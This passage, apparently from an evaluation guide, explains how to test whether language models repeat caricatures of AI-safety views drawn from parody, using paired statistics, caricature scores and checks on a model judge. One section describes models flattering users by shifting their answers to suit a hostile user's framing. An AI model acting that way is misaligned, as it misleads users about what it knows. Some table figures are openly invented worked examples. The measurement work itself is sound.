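The answers aren't independent, however, because each question appears in both conditions. Some questions tend to get wrong answers whatever the search results contain, and others rarely do. A paired analysis removes much of this variation by comparing the answers to each question across the two conditions, so it also requires data on how those answers changed.

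| | Repeats the claim with satire | Doesn't repeat it with satire |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim without satire | 8 | 4 |
| Doesn't repeat it without satire | 23 | 165 |

Adding satire made 23 answers worse and 4 better. The difference is still 19 out of 200, or 9.5 points, but the standard error is now

√(23 + 4 − (23 − 4)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.025.

Pairing the answers narrows the interval to about 4.6 to 14.4 points. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 4 would happen about 0.03% of the time if satire made no difference. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.2%. Pairing helps more when the answers are similar in the two conditions, and it wouldn't help if the errors with satire were unrelated to the errors without it.

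Questions about the same parody can also resemble one another. If the 200 questions come from only 20 parodies, the assistant may mistake one parody for a sincere claim and get all ten of its questions wrong. The tester should then treat the parody as the unit of analysis, for example by bootstrapping whole parodies instead of single questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how political wording affects language models, did a similar check. All 40 of its comparisons were statistically significant in paired tests, and 38 remained significant after the analysis accounted for questions sharing a topic.

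### Caricature without parody

Language models tend to simplify groups' opinions, so a caricature in an answer doesn't show that the model has learned from parody. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. All 60 demographic groups they examined were closer to overall public opinion than any of the models was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers matched the most common liberal ones but didn't reflect how much liberals disagree. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions.

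Those models are very old, but newer work has found a similar loss of variety when models imitate experts. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six professionals who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. They then had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, play matching experts, and sampled each model ten times. The models' answers were consistent, but they varied less than the experts' answers and clustered towards the middle of the scale, so consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. The comparison with individual experts is small, and most of the models were no longer current in 2026, so a tester would need to check whether the latest models show the same pattern when imitating alignment researchers.

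Training can reduce the problem. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that further training on survey results made models much better at predicting how opinions are distributed within a group, even for groups absent from the training data. But no comparable collection of surveys exists for alignment researchers.

Models may also describe a group as outsiders see it. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. When researchers assigned a model an identity, its answers tended to resemble what outsiders think of the group more than what members think of themselves. One explanation is that outsiders, as well as members, may write the texts that mention an identity. The same could happen with "AI doomer", a label that critics often use and many of the people it describes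 reject. Asking the same question about "doomers" and about "people who expect AI to cause human extinction" would show how much the label affects a model's answers.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of caricature in longer texts. They define caricature as individuation (readers could tell the persona from a generic person) combined with exaggeration of the traits that set the persona apart. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it focused on identity, but its comments as an unspecified person were about electronics.

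To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the persona's texts from those of an unspecified person. To measure exaggeration, they found the words typical of the persona and the words typical of the topic, then calculated how far each text leaned towards the persona's words. The exaggeration score is

(*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*),

where *s* is the lean of the persona's texts on the topic, *a* is the lean of an unspecified person's texts on the same topic, and *b* is the lean of the persona's texts when the prompt gives no topic. A score near 0 means that the persona writes about the topic much as anyone would. A score near 1 means that the persona has almost crowded out the topic.

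To apply this method to AI safety, a tester could have a model write a safety researcher's forum comments about gardening. If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.34, the exaggeration score is 0.6, probably because the comments keep mentioning the end of the world. The method would work less well for comments about AI, since words such as "alignment" belong to both the persona and the topic. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so the tester should include both. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since GPT-4's comments as a woman scored low even though some praised a new vacuum cleaner.

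Ordinary summarising can distort opinions too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes:

- a statement about a specific group or number becomes a statement about a whole category;
- a past result becomes a general claim in the present tense;
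- a finding becomes a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made conclusions broader in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the test. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for expert human writers. Broad conclusions appeared more often when the models were asked to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did best, and several didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

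These changes would turn surveys of AI researchers into something close to a caricature. "In late 2023, the median respondent put the risk at 5%, and some put it much higher" could become "AI researchers fear that AI will wipe out humanity". The second version omits the date, the number and the group surveyed, with no joke intended. Peters and Chin-Yee treated any broadening as an error, even when the evidence might have supported it, so their figures don't show how many of the summaries were false.

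### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

If a model answers that MIRI has given up on preventing an AI catastrophe, it may have taken the title of "Death With Dignity" literally, but the answer could have several other causes.

The best sign that a model's answer draws on parody is a detail that the parody's author invented. If the model describes "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's official strategy, the claim almost certainly came from the joke, either directly or through someone who took it seriously. An answer that only calls MIRI defeatist could have come from many sources. Testers who write their own parodies should therefore give each one a few distinctive but unimportant details, such as a made-up date or committee name, and search the answers for them.

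The model may instead be repeating sincere but hostile criticism. *MillStone* (2025) tests whether the arguments in supplied sources change the stance of nine leading models on debatable issues. A tester could use a similar design here, giving the model one of three pages: a parody claiming that MIRI had given up, a serious editorial of the same length making the same claim, or an accurate account. If the parody and the editorial raise the error rate equally, the model seems to follow whatever it reads, and recognizing satire better wouldn't prevent the errors caused by the editorial. If only the editorial raises the rate, the model already disregards the parody.

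Another possibility is flattery, where the model tells users what they seem to want to hear. In *Framing the Narrative*, the stance of ten models shifted by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale depending on which side's political terms the question used, and by 1.14 points depending on which side's assumptions it was worded around. Information about the user had a similar influence. To check for flattery, the tester can ask the same question as a neutral user, as someone who works on alignment and as someone who thinks the field is ridiculous. If the caricature appears only for the last user, the model is probably capable of a better answer than the one it gave that user.

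An outdated answer was correct at some point. A model that still describes MIRI as mainly a technical research group has missed the 2024 change of strategy, whereas "MIRI has given up" is wrong for every date in the answer key. The tester can ask about a particular year or give the model MIRI's current strategy page. If the model answers correctly once it has the page, it was missing information, but that alone doesn't show where the wrong answer came from.

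Finally, the model may have overgeneralised from Yudkowsky's real pessimism to everyone at MIRI. The colleague who explained the April 2022 post had surveyed MIRI's researchers about a year earlier and received only five answers about the chance of disaster: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He cited them as evidence against the claim that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. To test for this error, the tester can give the model the five answers and ask for a summary. If it replies that MIRI's researchers consider disaster nearly certain, it can make the error without being shown any parody.

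Causes can also combine, so it helps to vary two at a time. The uptake rates in the table below are all invented, and those for neutral users come from the worked example.

| | No satire in the results | Satire in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 6% | 15.5% |
| User who ridicules the field | 14% | 24% |

Satire adds 9.5 points for neutral users and 10 for hostile users, while hostility adds 8 points without satire and 8.5 with it. The two effects appear to be independent here, so removing the satire would leave most of the flattery in place. A much larger increase in the bottom right cell would have suggested that the model uses the parody mainly when it suits the user.

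These checks work best for pages that the tester supplies. They can't prove that a particular joke in the training data caused an answer. Asking the model where it learned something isn't reliable either, because it may invent a source. To test the effect of training data, the tester needs the comparison between matched models.

### Checking a model that acts as judge

A full test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to score by hand. Another language model can score them, but it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. For example, if the scoring model would itself answer that MIRI has given up, it would mark that caricature as correct.

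The tester should give the judge the relevant entry from the key and a narrow question, such as "Does this answer state as fact that MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI?" The judge shouldn't see which model wrote the answer or whether the search results contained satire. It should also quote the words that support its verdict, so that a person can find mistakes more easily.

People who know the field then label a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers a useful example of how to compare the labels with the verdicts. It compares human labels with language models' verdicts on whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote a post. Besides Cohen's kappa, it reports the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which show whether a judge tends to miss cases or flag too many. For uptake,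 these are the share of real cases that the judge catches and the share of answers without uptake that it wrongly flags.

Since uptake may be rare, a random sample of 100 answers might contain only six cases, too few to estimate the true positive rate. The tester can label extra answers that the judge flagged, as long as the calculation corrects for having chosen more of them. It also helps to plant answers whose correct score is obvious:

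- a caricature in a serious, scholarly tone;
- an accurate account of a position that sounds absurd;
- an answer that describes a parody and identifies it as one;
- a correct answer that is much shorter than the others.

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct the results:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose the judge that produced the 6% and 15.5% in the worked example catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of other answers. The corrected rates are then about 3.4% and 14.4%, so the effect of satire rises from 9.5 to about 10.9 percentage points.

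The correction is wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions. When the search results include satire, more answers will mention the parody to warn the user about it, and the judge may wrongly flag those too. If the false positive rate is 10% with satire and 3% without, the corrected rates are about 6.9% and 3.4%. The effect shrinks to 3.4 points because most of the original difference came from the judge's errors. The human sample should therefore be large enough to estimate the error rates in each condition separately, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates.

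A model judge can check whether an explanation contains the points listed in the key, but it is a poor substitute for people who hold the view being explained. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that language models are useful for piloting a survey but not for replacing experts. For the ideological Turing test, the tester can use a model to remove obviously bad explanations and then send the rest to people who hold the view.
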